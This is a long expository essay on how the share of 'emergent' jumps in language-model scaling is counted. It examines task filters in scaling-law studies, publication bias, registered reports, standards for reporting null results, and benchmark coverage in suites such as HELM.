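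| Prompting and training techniques | 12 | Unknown |

MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, has the biggest effect on the total. It is one panel in the survey's main figure and three rows in its table of emergent abilities, but the list counts each subject separately, so virology and marketing are two abilities. If MMLU counted once, the total would fall from 137 to 87. Counting subjects separately can be useful, because performance might have jumped on some and improved smoothly on others. But the subjects share an answer format and were tested on the same models. According to Zhao and colleagues, abrupt gains on MMLU come mainly from learning to answer in that format. A model that suddenly learns the format could begin to score above chance in dozens of subjects at once.

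The curves behind the MMLU entries also have few points. All 51 come from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model family with four sizes, and 44 of the tasks emerge only at the largest size. Training that model took about 66 times as much compute as training the next largest. A task could improve gradually over that range and still appear on the list.

MMLU scores look different across a much denser set of models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang, who analysed scores on 12 benchmarks, six of them for 1,186 public models and six for 4,569. None of the 12, including MMLU, showed a sharp transition. We at least know how many benchmarks were checked, but the method could easily miss jumps. Sun and Wang pooled models built in many different ways, and if each family jumps at a different size, the pooled curve will rise gradually. They also analysed whole benchmarks instead of single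 subjects.

The 12 techniques, which are not tasks, include chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and several variations on it. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps large models but doesn't help small ones, or harms them. This definition concerns the difference between two scaling curves, one with the technique and one without, and both could be smooth. There is no obvious list of all the techniques people have tried, so it may not be possible to calculate a base rate for them.

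Some of the remaining entries overlap. Three-digit addition and subtraction is listed as a result from the GPT-3 paper and again as part of BIG-bench's modified arithmetic. TruthfulQA is listed because of Gopher's results, but BIG-bench's version is not, because performance on it showed no relation to scale. When a test gives different results in different set-ups, a list of positive examples includes only the set-up with the jump. Wei ends by asking readers to email him any emergent abilities he has missed, which is a reasonable way to collect examples but can only increase the total.

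Wei compiled the list to help further research, and he did not hide or misreport anything in it. But the list contains only half of the information needed to work out how often jumps occur, and he and his colleagues had already published the other half for BIG-bench.

Other writers then repeated Wei's count of 137. *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a news article in The Decoder, cites it in answer to whether such leaps are the exception. Berti and colleagues also refer readers to the 137 abilities without mentioning how many tasks were candidates. They chose papers partly by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which is less likely to appear in papers that report only smooth curves.

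The count can also get smaller when it is repeated. Du and colleagues write that Wei and colleagues found emergent abilities on four BIG-bench tasks. The main figure has four BIG-bench panels, so they may have left out the 67 tasks in the appendix. Other retellings give no number. A post on the forum LessWrong that shared the survey described it as strong evidence that language models "often" have surprising jumps. The appendix arguably supports that claim about frequency for BIG-bench, but the eight panels do not. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, repeats the survey's definition and notes that the survey has more than 5,500 citations.

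The full list of 137 emergent abilities is on Wei's website, although Berti and colleagues say it is in the survey's appendix. Their mistake could help a careful reader, because the appendix includes both the 67 BIG-bench tasks on that list and the 143 left off it.

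## Studies of predictable scaling and the tasks they leave out

Researchers forecast a large model's performance by fitting a curve to the scores of smaller models and extending it. This only works on tasks where the smaller models already do better than chance. If the researchers drop the other tasks, few of the remaining ones will show a sudden improvement at larger scale, and readers could conclude that such improvements are rarer than they are.

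### A filter for tasks that rise early

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of text. (Downstream tasks are benchmarks, as opposed to the prediction of text itself.) They predicted a model's loss from its training compute, then its average error on the tasks from its loss, using

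average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are numbers fitted to the data. When the loss is high, the last term is close to zero and the error stays near ε. As the loss falls, that term grows and the error drops. Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. For one of the text collections, the prediction was within 0.05% of the true value.

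That average covers 17 of the 46 tasks they considered. A task qualified only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 percentage points above chance. The largest model used about 60 times as much compute as the longest-trained model of that size. Any task on which performance stays at chance until some point within that sixtyfold range is therefore excluded, whether performance then rises suddenly or gradually.

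The five invented tasks in the section on benchmarks show how the choice of tasks changes the share that count as jumps. With nine models, two of the five tasks (40%) count as jumps. The benchmark builder kept two hard tasks, and one of them (50%) counts as a jump. A forecaster who keeps only tasks on which the model with a compute of 100 scores at least 10% is left with A and B, and neither counts as a jump (0%).

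Gadre and colleagues say they used the filter to make sure they were measuring signal instead of noise. Their formula shows why they needed some kind of filter. Suppose accuracy on a four-option task is 0.3 points above chance at a loss of 4. At a loss of 2.5, the gain over chance would be 6 points if γ is 2 and 27 points if γ is 3. On a test of 1,000 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so researchers can't tell from the small models' scores which value of γ is right.

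The paper states its rule for filtering tasks, names all 17 tasks, and leaves harder tests and the prediction of single tasks to future work. The rule also suits the paper's purpose of helping developers choose between training recipes with little compute, because a task on which every small model scores at chance can't help with that choice. But the title and abstract mention only "downstream tasks", so someone who reads no further could take the result to apply to tasks in general.

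Gadre and colleagues also report that including tasks near chance, such as MMLU, doesn't invalidate their results. This offers limited reassurance about jumps, because tasks with flat scores make an average easier to predict as long as they stay flat. If a forecast puts the average error on 17 tasks at 50% when it is really 52%, the forecast is off by 3.8% of the true value. Adding 29 four-option tasks on which every model guesses, with a constant error of 75%, reduces that to 1.1%.

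### Smooth averages of uneven tasks

Predictions for single tasks were much worse than those for the average. The table gives the size of the prediction error for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true error rate, for each training dataset.

| Task | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96 | 5.21 | 26.06 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01 | 14.39 | 16.55 |
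| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 16.80 | 8.44 | 1.92 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 79.58 | 25.73 | 81.96 |
| Average of the 17 tasks | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.94 |

All of these individual tasks except OpenBookQA passed the filter, so an early rise did not make a task easy to forecast. Even the forecast of the average depended heavily on one fairly large model. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

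Average performance can improve smoothly even when performance on single tasks jumps, as in the earlier example of PaLM's BIG-bench average. *EdgeBench* (2026) finds that jagged curves average to an S-shaped one when, roughly, there are many tasks and they improve at similar times and speeds. That analysis concerns progress over time instead of model size, but the averaging works in much the same way. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how benchmarks relate to each other, concludes that scaling curves can predict aggregate scores and still mislead about particular abilities.

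Trends on easy and hard questions can also offset each other within one task, as Wu and Lo (2024) found on tasks with reported jumps. Performance on the easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again, and the overall score began to climb steeply once the second rise started. A filter based on the overall score would discard such a task even though the small models' answers were changing systematically.

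*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* argues that forecasting a model's performance on multiple-choice tasks requires predicting the probability it will give to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

### All 46 tasks, sorted by shape

Because Gadre and colleagues released all their results, others could examine the 29 tasks left out of the average. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted accuracy against loss for all 46 tasks and sorted the curves into six classes.

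| Class | What happens to accuracy as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises, with little variation around the trend |
| Inverse | It falls |
| Nonmonotonic | It switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | It rises, with large variation around the trend |
| Trendless | It is flat, or too scattered to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | It is flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

They found that 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) scaled predictably. The other 28 fall into five irregular classes, and only the breakthrough class matches the usual picture of a jump. The paper's text gives only a combined total for these classes, while its plots show the split. If each class has at least one task, that total is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 24 breakthroughs, so the 61% of tasks that scaled irregularly is not a base rate for jumps.

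Even the breakthrough class may include some fairly gradual curves. An earlier version of the paper labelled the same group of plots as tasks better described by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Some sigmoids are steep, but others climb as gradually as the curves in the invented example.

The filter didn't cleanly separate predictable tasks from irregular ones. Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks include Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, which Lourie and colleagues classify as nonmonotonic in the same data. That leaves at most 16 predictable tasks among the 17, so the filter must have excluded at least two of the 18 predictable tasks.

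Lourie and colleagues defined the classes informally and sorted the curves by judgement. They argue that researchers who disagreed about particular curves could also disagree about formal criteria. That is fair, but the boundary between "predictable" and "noisy" remains uncertain. They do report a measure of how well the fitted curve matches each task. Researchers arguing that scaling laws are unreliable have some reason to keep the predictable class small, just as those writing about emergence have some reason to find jumps.

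The 46 tasks are also a small and uneven sample. HellaSwag appears twice, once with ten solved examples and once with none. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger population, 18 out of 46 would be consistent with a true share from about 26% to 54%. The tasks were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Performance on some of the 46 tasks classified as trendless could still jump in larger models, because none of the models studied had more than 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters still got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right, so a study that stopped at that size would probably have classified three-digit addition as trendless.

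*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 39% figure, reporting that "as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably", but does not give the number of tasks or the size of the models. It adds that a careful choice of metric can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

### The same task in a different set-up

Lourie, Hu and Cho also checked whether a task's performance curve keeps its shape when another team tests it. Ten of the tasks had also appeared in DataDecide, a project in which Magnusson and colleagues trained many small models on different collections of text. Lourie and colleagues took 200 checkpoints, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five text collections and eight points in training. They measured every model's loss on the same text so that they could plot both sets of results on the same horizontal axis.

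The two projects differed in the details of their models, their prompts and the number of solved examples. They also differed in whether a model chose between labelled options or filled in a blank. Three tasks illustrate how much such differences can matter:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Rises | Rises, with a different shape and amount of noise |
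| Commonsense QA | Nonmonotonic | Clean, predictable rise |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | Trendless |

The BoolQ results differed because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend, which appeared over the wider range in the other project. The Commonsense QA difference is harder to explain. Gadre and colleagues' version offered fewer answer choices, but several other things also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The shape of a task's curve evidently depends on the set-up as well as on the models.

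SIQA, a test of social reasoning, made up a tenth of the comparison and turned out to be unusable, because the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments marked wrong answers as correct. Lourie and colleagues left the task out of their analyses. A wrong answer key is a good reason to distrust a strange curve, but researchers are more likely to find such an error when the curve looks strange than when it looks right.

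The text used to measure loss also affects the results. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so models trained on it probably predict code badly for reasons that have little to do with answering questions in English. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for a predictable trend in their own set-up before relying on one.

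Poor training could also cause irregular results in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues varied hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They saw no scaling law for the loss when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

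Bad tuning probably explains little of the irregularity among the 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues searched through 435 small models for good settings, although they didn't repeat the search for every amount of training data. More importantly, the classification is based on plots of accuracy against loss. If models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, a badly tuned model will have a higher loss but still fall on the same curve. Bad settings would distort a plot of accuracy against compute much more.

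### Predicting emergent tasks from their neighbours

Ye and colleagues trained statistical models on past BIG-bench results to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples. The tasks they dropped included those on which every language model scored zero and those with fewer than 100 questions. This left 56,143 results from 51 language models on 313 tasks, counting subtasks separately.

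These filters affect the share of jumps differently from the one Gadre and colleagues used. The first filter keeps a task on which only the largest model succeeds but may drop one on which no model has yet succeeded. Flat tasks are null results, so dropping them raises the share of jumps among the tasks that remain. In the 2022 count of BIG-bench tasks, removing every flat task would raise the share of jumps from 32% to 41%. Ye and colleagues' filter would have a smaller effect, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice task scores above zero. The 100-question minimum removes tests on which luck can easily produce a false jump, but it may also remove some real jumps.

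To measure accuracy, Ye and colleagues used

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean score)

so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. R² was 0.94 for tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent and 0.95 for the rest. The gap is small, but R² depends on how widely scores vary within each group. If, hypothetically, the standard deviation were 30 points for emergent tasks and 20 for the others, those values would correspond to typical errors of 7.3 and 4.5 points.

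A larger problem for forecasting jumps is that Ye and colleagues assigned results to the training and test sets at random. The test set might include PaLM's score on a task with two solved examples, while the training set included its scores on that task with one and three. The predictor then only has to fill a gap between two known scores. If the training scores already show PaLM's jump, predicting that it also occurs with two examples is easy.

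Scores on modified arithmetic were among the most predictable, despite the task's well-known jump in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the predictor learned about the jump from results for other models or other numbers of solved examples. They expect that predicting a jump from a description of the task alone would still be difficult.

They also tried harder ways of dividing the data. In the hardest, the predictor had seen no result from any model family in the test set on any task in the test set, and R² fell from 95% to 86%. That is still fairly good, but the predictor could learn about the tasks from other families, including large models that had already succeeded. A developer about to train the largest model yet has no such results. Even with the random division, scores were harder to predict for larger models.

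### The problems left out of the GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI faced the developer's version of the problem when it forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, which the company registered before training finished. It extrapolated from smaller models using

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

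where C is training compute, α and k are fitted numbers, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula can't use a problem that one of the small models never solves.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the set, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. The forecast it plotted, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

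This filter is much looser than requiring a score 10 points above chance, because with enough attempts a developer can detect a pass rate of one in a thousand. It therefore keeps many problems on which a small model would score zero in an ordinary test. But a problem that small models never solve and GPT-4 usually solves would most likely be among the 15 that OpenAI excluded. The forecast is good evidence that performance on most of HumanEval was predictable, but it provides none about the problems most likely to show a jump.

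### Dropping tasks or changing the measure

Later work has made the choice of predictable tasks more systematic. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how well scaling laws predicted the scores of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. It recommends that developers base decisions on tasks with low noise and low prediction error. This is sensible for comparing training recipes, but if someone chose tasks this way and then reported how well scaling laws work on them, the result would partly reflect how the tasks were chosen.

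Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast each task separately instead of using an average score. They trained a neural network on records of how accuracy changes during training, then used it to predict the rest of a new run from the first 20%. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted to each task were off by an average of 3.56 points, even though they were given the model's future loss.

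Those averages don't show whether the network predicted any jumps. The errors that Hu and colleagues list for individual benchmarks match the published averages if 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects, so MMLU dominates the result. Always predicting a task's average score from the training data would have been off by only about 4.1 points. When scores change that little, a method can have a low average error and still miss the few tasks whose scores change abruptly.

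Another option is to keep the late-rising tasks and change the measure. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of open models, acknowledges that many tasks appear emergent. The models' developers removed noisy tasks, such as the code-reasoning test CruxEval, from their averages. But for small models they also scored tasks by the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure can improve while a model still picks the wrong option, so developers no longer have to drop a task just because small models score at chance. Wei and colleagues had noted, though, that this kind of gradual improvement doesn't show when the ordinary score will start to rise.

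## Publishing results whatever they show

Studies of predictable scaling usually list the tasks they left out, but readers have no such record of results that nobody publishes. The most direct remedy is for a journal to accept a study before anyone knows its results.

In the earlier example, jumps made up 10% of tested tasks but 47% of published results, because the author, the company and the reviewers were each half as likely to let a null result through as a jump. If the reviewers decided without seeing results, jumps would make up 31% of published results. If authors also lost their reason to shelve null results, that share would fall to 18%. The remaining difference between 18% and 10% comes from the company's preference, which a journal can't control.

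### From plan to guaranteed publication

Robert Rosenthal, who later described the file drawer problem, suggested in 1966 that reviewers should judge a study only by its procedures. As Chambers and Tzavella recount in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (2022), a parapsychology journal followed a version of this idea from 1976 to 1992, unnoticed by mainstream science. Psychology journals launched the modern format, the registered report, in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* puts the number of journals that now offer it at over 300. It works as follows:

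1. The researchers submit a plan with their question, any hypotheses, their methods and their intended analysis, before they collect the data.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. The journal grants "in principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence.
4. The researchers deposit the approved plan in a repository, either publicly or under a temporary embargo, and carry out the study.
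5. They submit the full paper, with any unplanned analyses labelled as such. Reviewers check that the researchers kept to the plan, but cannot reject the paper because of its results or because they have thought of a new objection to the method.

The promise to publish doesn't cover careless work. The plan can include quality checks that the study must pass, as long as they don't depend on the main result. Chambers edits registered reports at three journals, and the two researchers report that none of these journals had rejected a paper at the final stage.

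### A registered scaling study

Most registered reports test hypotheses, whereas someone counting jumps may have no hypothesis at all. Chambers and Tzavella think the format can still work, and give the example of a marine biologist who measures fish and plankton to assess the health of an ecosystem. The biologist can decide beforehand how to take the measurements and which outcomes would support which conclusions. A count of jumps is a similar kind of measurement. An invented plan for one might look like this:

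| Decision | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task in a named suite that has at least 500 questions |
| Models | All eight sizes of one model family, with the training compute of each |
| Prompts | Five per task, all used with every model, and the average score reported |
| Metrics | Accuracy for the main count, and the probability of the correct answer as a second measure |
| Definition of a jump | At least four models within 5 points of chance, then a score 30 points above chance after at most a tenfold increase in compute |
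| Quality check | The largest model answers 90% of a set of easy questions in the same format |
| Reporting | A label for every task, including those too noisy to classify |

If the team tries a sixth prompt after seeing a flat curve and the largest model suddenly succeeds, the team can report this as an unplanned finding, but the task still counts as flat in the main result.

Good prompts are hard to write before anyone has tried the task. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, discuss the same difficulty with hyperparameters. They suggest that researchers register the method of choosing the settings, or run preliminary experiments and keep them separate from the main test. Researchers studying scaling could likewise choose prompts using questions excluded from the main test, with the same number of attempts for every model.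 Bell and Kampman add that even a registered plan gives only one of many defensible analyses, so they recommend reporting the results under all reasonable choices. Readers could then see, for example, if a jump in performance appeared with only one of five prompts.

The format has less effect on which tasks people study. Journals may still judge whether a question is important when they review the plan, and reviewers might find a proposal about hard tasks more important than one about trivia. When the models and the benchmark are both public, a team could also run the tests first, see jumps, and then submit a plan to look for them. Newly written questions would make this harder.

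Reviewing the plan typically delays the start of research by several months, according to Chambers and Tzavella, and newer models may come out in the meantime. *Practical routes to preregistration* notes that later changes to a plan can only be minor and need the editor's approval. The plan could still cover newer models if it gave a rule for choosing the model family instead of naming one, such as the newest public family with at least six sizes on the day testing begins. The delay wouldn't change the share of tasks on which GPT-3's performance jumped, but that share would be less useful to an evaluator trying to forecast a newer model.

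Early feedback partly makes up for the wait. Bell and Kampman argue that it should be especially welcome in machine learning because computing is so expensive. A reviewer who points out a hundredfold gap between two planned model sizes is much more helpful before training than after.

### What happened in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on registered reports. It compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

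If the two groups differed only in publication bias, the true odds of a positive result would be 44 to 56 and the published odds 96 to 4. The first section's formula would then give a b/a of about 1/31, meaning that a negative result would be about one thirty-first as likely to be published as a positive one. But the groups differ in other ways, so this figure is probably too extreme.

Chambers and Tzavella point out that researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their paper whatever the results. Researchers who choose registered reports may also be unusually careful. In ordinary papers, some researchers may have tried several analyses until one supported the hypothesis. This is a serious bias, but it turns negative results into positive ones instead of hiding them.

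Two other explanations seem less important. Registered reports include many repetitions of earlier studies, but the preprint of *An excess of positive results* reports that leaving out direct replications only raised their share of positive results from 44% to 50%. Registered reports and standard papers might also have covered different topics. O'Mahony (2023, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*) matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and still found that fewer of the registered reports' hypotheses were supported. O'Mahony says further research is needed to establish the cause.

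*Study preregistration* reports that 16% of hypotheses in preregistered parapsychology studies had significant results, compared with 47% in studies without preregistration. If parapsychological effects do not exist, which the paper allows is possible, neither group can have tested riskier hypotheses than the other, so the gap would have to come from how people conducted or reported the research.

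Preregistration alone, in which researchers publish a plan but no journal promises to accept the paper, may not be enough to get results published whatever they show. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. Two earlier comparisons had found a lower share (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered studies. The 2023 comparison included only studies that had appeared in journals, so it could not include preregistered studies that researchers abandoned after a negative result.

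These percentages can't be applied to research on emergent abilities, because a smooth scaling curve can support a hypothesis as well as a jump can. But they suggest that promising to publish results whatever they show can change a literature a great deal.

### What machine learning has tried

In 2019, Gencoglu and colleagues proposed that machine learning reviewers assess a hypothesis and an experimental design, and that authors run the experiments only after acceptance. They called this results-blind review, but it is essentially a registered report. In psychology, results-blind review usually means that authors already have their results but withhold them from reviewers. Karl and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach for machine learning, in which authors first submit a version without results, then add them for a second round where the results could still affect the decision.

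| Format | When the experiments take place | Can reviewers reject the paper for its results? |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration alone | After the researchers register a plan | Yes |
| Registered report | After acceptance | No |
| Results-blind review, as in psychology | Before submission | No |
| Two-round review proposed by Karl and colleagues | Before submission | Yes, in the second round |

The last two formats avoid the long wait, which suits a fast-moving field. But researchers already know their results when they write the first version, so they can still choose the task or metric that gives the best curve. The two-round format would probably weaken reviewers' preference for impressive results without removing it.

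Both proposals also need reviewers' time. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that there are too few good reviewers for their process to cover every paper, and the shortage has probably become worse. According to figures Lee cites, submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. The shortage matters less for scaling studies than for most research, because a single registered report could cover a whole task suite. Reviewers would assess one plan for perhaps a hundred null results.

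Conferences have tried preregistration on a small scale. Bell and Kampman wrote in 2021 that major conferences had held several workshops only for preregistered work. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on preregistration in machine learning, but Karl and colleagues judged in 2024 that the practice had not caught on. They partly attributed this to the speed of the field and the flexibility researchers need.

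Venues for negative results have a mixed record. When Karl and colleagues wrote, the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" was still active, and its 2023 meeting had covered failures of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-3). They also considered the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP a promising step. But an online journal for negative results in natural language processing had seen little activity in recent years, and nobody had followed up another journal's 2011 special issue on unexpected results.

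Even a thriving venue of this kind might not correct the published share of jumps, because the workshops ask mainly for surprising failures. Karl and colleagues themselves see little sense in publishing a predictable negative result. Researchers expect smooth scaling curves, so these venues would attract flat and worsening tasks and leave most smooth ones unpublished. In the 2022 survey's BIG-bench counts, jumps made up 39% of the smooth, emergent and flat tasks combined. If every jump and every flat task were published but no smooth task was, the share would be 60%.

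Karl and colleagues expect some negative results to be easier to publish than others, but argue that the same is true of positive results, so the problem would get no worse. That is a fair defence of negative-results venues in general, but it doesn't help anyone calculating a base rate from what those venues publish.

### Who benefits from published failures

Karl and colleagues mainly object to judging papers by predictive performance alone, but they also argue that leaving failures unpublished wastes effort. Thousands of researchers work on similar problems, and without a record of failures they spend time and computing power on ideas that others have already tried. Failures can also lead to better methods. In the 1990s, researchers described how the training signal fades in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and others then designed a network to overcome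 the problem.

They also discuss the objection that a method may have failed only because of a bug or bad settings. They answer that a method may also have succeeded only because of lucky settings or a convenient choice of data, so reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases. This is the right standard for reviewers, but in scaling research, people still question the prompt and the scoring more when a curve is flat than when it jumps.

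Lee argues that leaving failed experiments unpublished once made economic sense, because searching for someone else's failed experiment could cost more than repeating it. Language models can now search and compare huge numbers of reports, which makes records of failures more useful. Lee also expects these records to improve the models, and cites a 2025 study in which data on failed chemical reactions helped a language model predict reaction outcomes.

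The search argument applies fairly well to research on emergent abilities. A language model could collect thousands of scores from the appendices of old papers, including curves that no later writer has mentioned. But it can't find scores that nobody released, and easier searching doesn't reduce the work of writing up a failure. Lee acknowledges that the paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments, and warns that a large number of careless failure reports could be worse than the current lack of reports.

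Lee also leaves open how to handle competitive risk and intellectual property, the main obstacles for companies. A temporary embargo on the plan would help a little, because a company could register its tasks and its definition of a jump without revealing an unreleased model. OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-4's coding performance shows that a company will sometimes commit to a prediction beforehand. However, in-principle acceptance binds only the journal and gives a company no reason to release scores that would embarrass it or help a rival. If the plan is public, outsiders can at least notice that the results never appeared.

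### What an informative null result includes

Because a flat scaling curve usually starts out ambiguous, its authors need to supply enough detail to show that the method was sound.

Researchers should report the size and training compute of every model they tested, because a flat curve up to 7 billion parameters is no evidence about a model with 70 billion. They should also list every prompt they tried, including the ones that failed, with the number of solved examples each contained and the scoring rule. Easy questions in the same format are a useful control. If the largest model fails those too, the set-up is probably at fault.

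The authors also need to work out the smallest gain their test could have detected. Suppose that guessing earns a score of c, and a model's true score is q. For a test with n questions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real gain, the smallest detectable gain is approximately

q − c = (1.645 × √(c(1 − c)) + 1.282 × √(q(1 − q))) / √n

A 90% chance of detection is a standard that some journals set for registered reports. For questions with four options, the formula gives these values:

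| Questions | Smallest detectable gain over chance |
|---|---|
| 32 | 24 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 500 | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points |

On a test with 32 questions, a model whose true score is 40% could easily get a result consistent with guessing. A flat curve on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that larger models are no better at the task.

Failing to detect a gain is also different from showing that there is none, and Chambers and Tzavella ask reviewers to watch for authors who confuse the two. One solution is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a gain is too small to matter. Suppose they choose 5 points, so that a true score below 30% counts as flat. If a model scores 26% on a test of 500 questions, they can be 95% confident that its true score is below about 29%, and they can call the result flat. With only 100 questions, that limit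 rises to about 33%, so the result is too noisy to classify.

Researchers who claim that performance on a task improves smoothly need different evidence. If one model scores 30% and the next, with a hundred times the compute, scores 70%, performance may have jumped somewhere in between. Researchers should therefore report the widest gap in compute between neighbouring models and the largest change in score across any one gap. Without closely spaced models, they can say that performance improved but not that it improved gradually.

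Karl and colleagues want researchers whose method failed to analyse why, or at least to offer an intuition. Requiring this for every flat curve would be a mistake. Few people would report dozens of flat tasks if each one needed an explanation, and explanations can be wrong, as the GPT-3 team's guess about Word in Context seems to have been. Karl and colleagues also ask for open and usable code, which is more valuable here. With the code, the prompts and the models' answers, another team can look for a scoring error or try a better prompt.

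## Broad task suites and fixed rules for counting jumps

Even a carefully reported null result covers only one task. To find out what share of tasks show a jump, researchers need a list of tasks drawn up before testing and a result for every task on it. Running a whole task suite provides both. The number of tasks in the suite is the denominator, and each smooth or flat curve is reported as a row in a table, so nobody has to decide whether it deserves its own paper.

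### How HELM filled in the missing scores

HELM, a suite from Stanford University, shows how patchy published results were before anyone ran such a list. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about stories or judging whether a film review is positive. They aimed to apply seven metrics to each: accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, and added 26 narrower scenarios on subjects such as reasoning and disinformation.

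"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested 30 prominent models from 12 organizations. Before this, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16. The new tests raised that to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models account for the missing results. The 17.9% includes tests by anyone, under any conditions, so the developers' own coverage can't have been higher. The original papers for two well-known models, T5 and one of Anthropic's, shared no evaluation datasets.

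Three scores out of 16 leave a lot of room for selection, and HELM removed most of it for the tasks on its list. The gap doesn't prove that anyone hid bad scores, because some models were older than some of the tests and several had no public results.

HELM did not count jumps. It tested 30 models from 12 organizations, an average of two or three per organization, which is too few for most scaling curves. Its seven metrics also don't settle the argument about exact match and partial credit, because they measure different qualities of a model instead of scoring the same ability in different ways. However, Liang and colleagues released every prompt and answer, so other researchers can rescore the answers.

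The HELM result that most resembles a jump is a threshold in win rates. Liang and colleagues compared the models head to head on accuracy and found what they call a threshold effect: every model that won more than 55% of its comparisons had at least 50 billion parameters. But a win rate depends on which other models are included, and a model could pass 55% by being slightly more accurate than most of them on every scenario, without a jump in accuracy on any scenario.

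### What developers report now

Developers still mostly report results on benchmarks they choose themselves. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Artificial Analysis, which scores many companies' models on its own list of 14 benchmarks, had covered 64.2% of its possible combinations.

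The 10.3% is not comparable with HELM's 17.9%, which counted tests run by anyone, on a much shorter list of benchmarks. Some scores are missing only because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out. On the other hand, Lin and Lin left out benchmarks with very few scores, which makes coverage look better than it was.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) also finds that leading developers have no shared set of benchmarks and publish results on the ones that show their own model's strengths. It gives the example of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, which have no published score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the score. In the formula from the first section, not running a test affects which tasks make up p, while withholding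 a score affects b/a.

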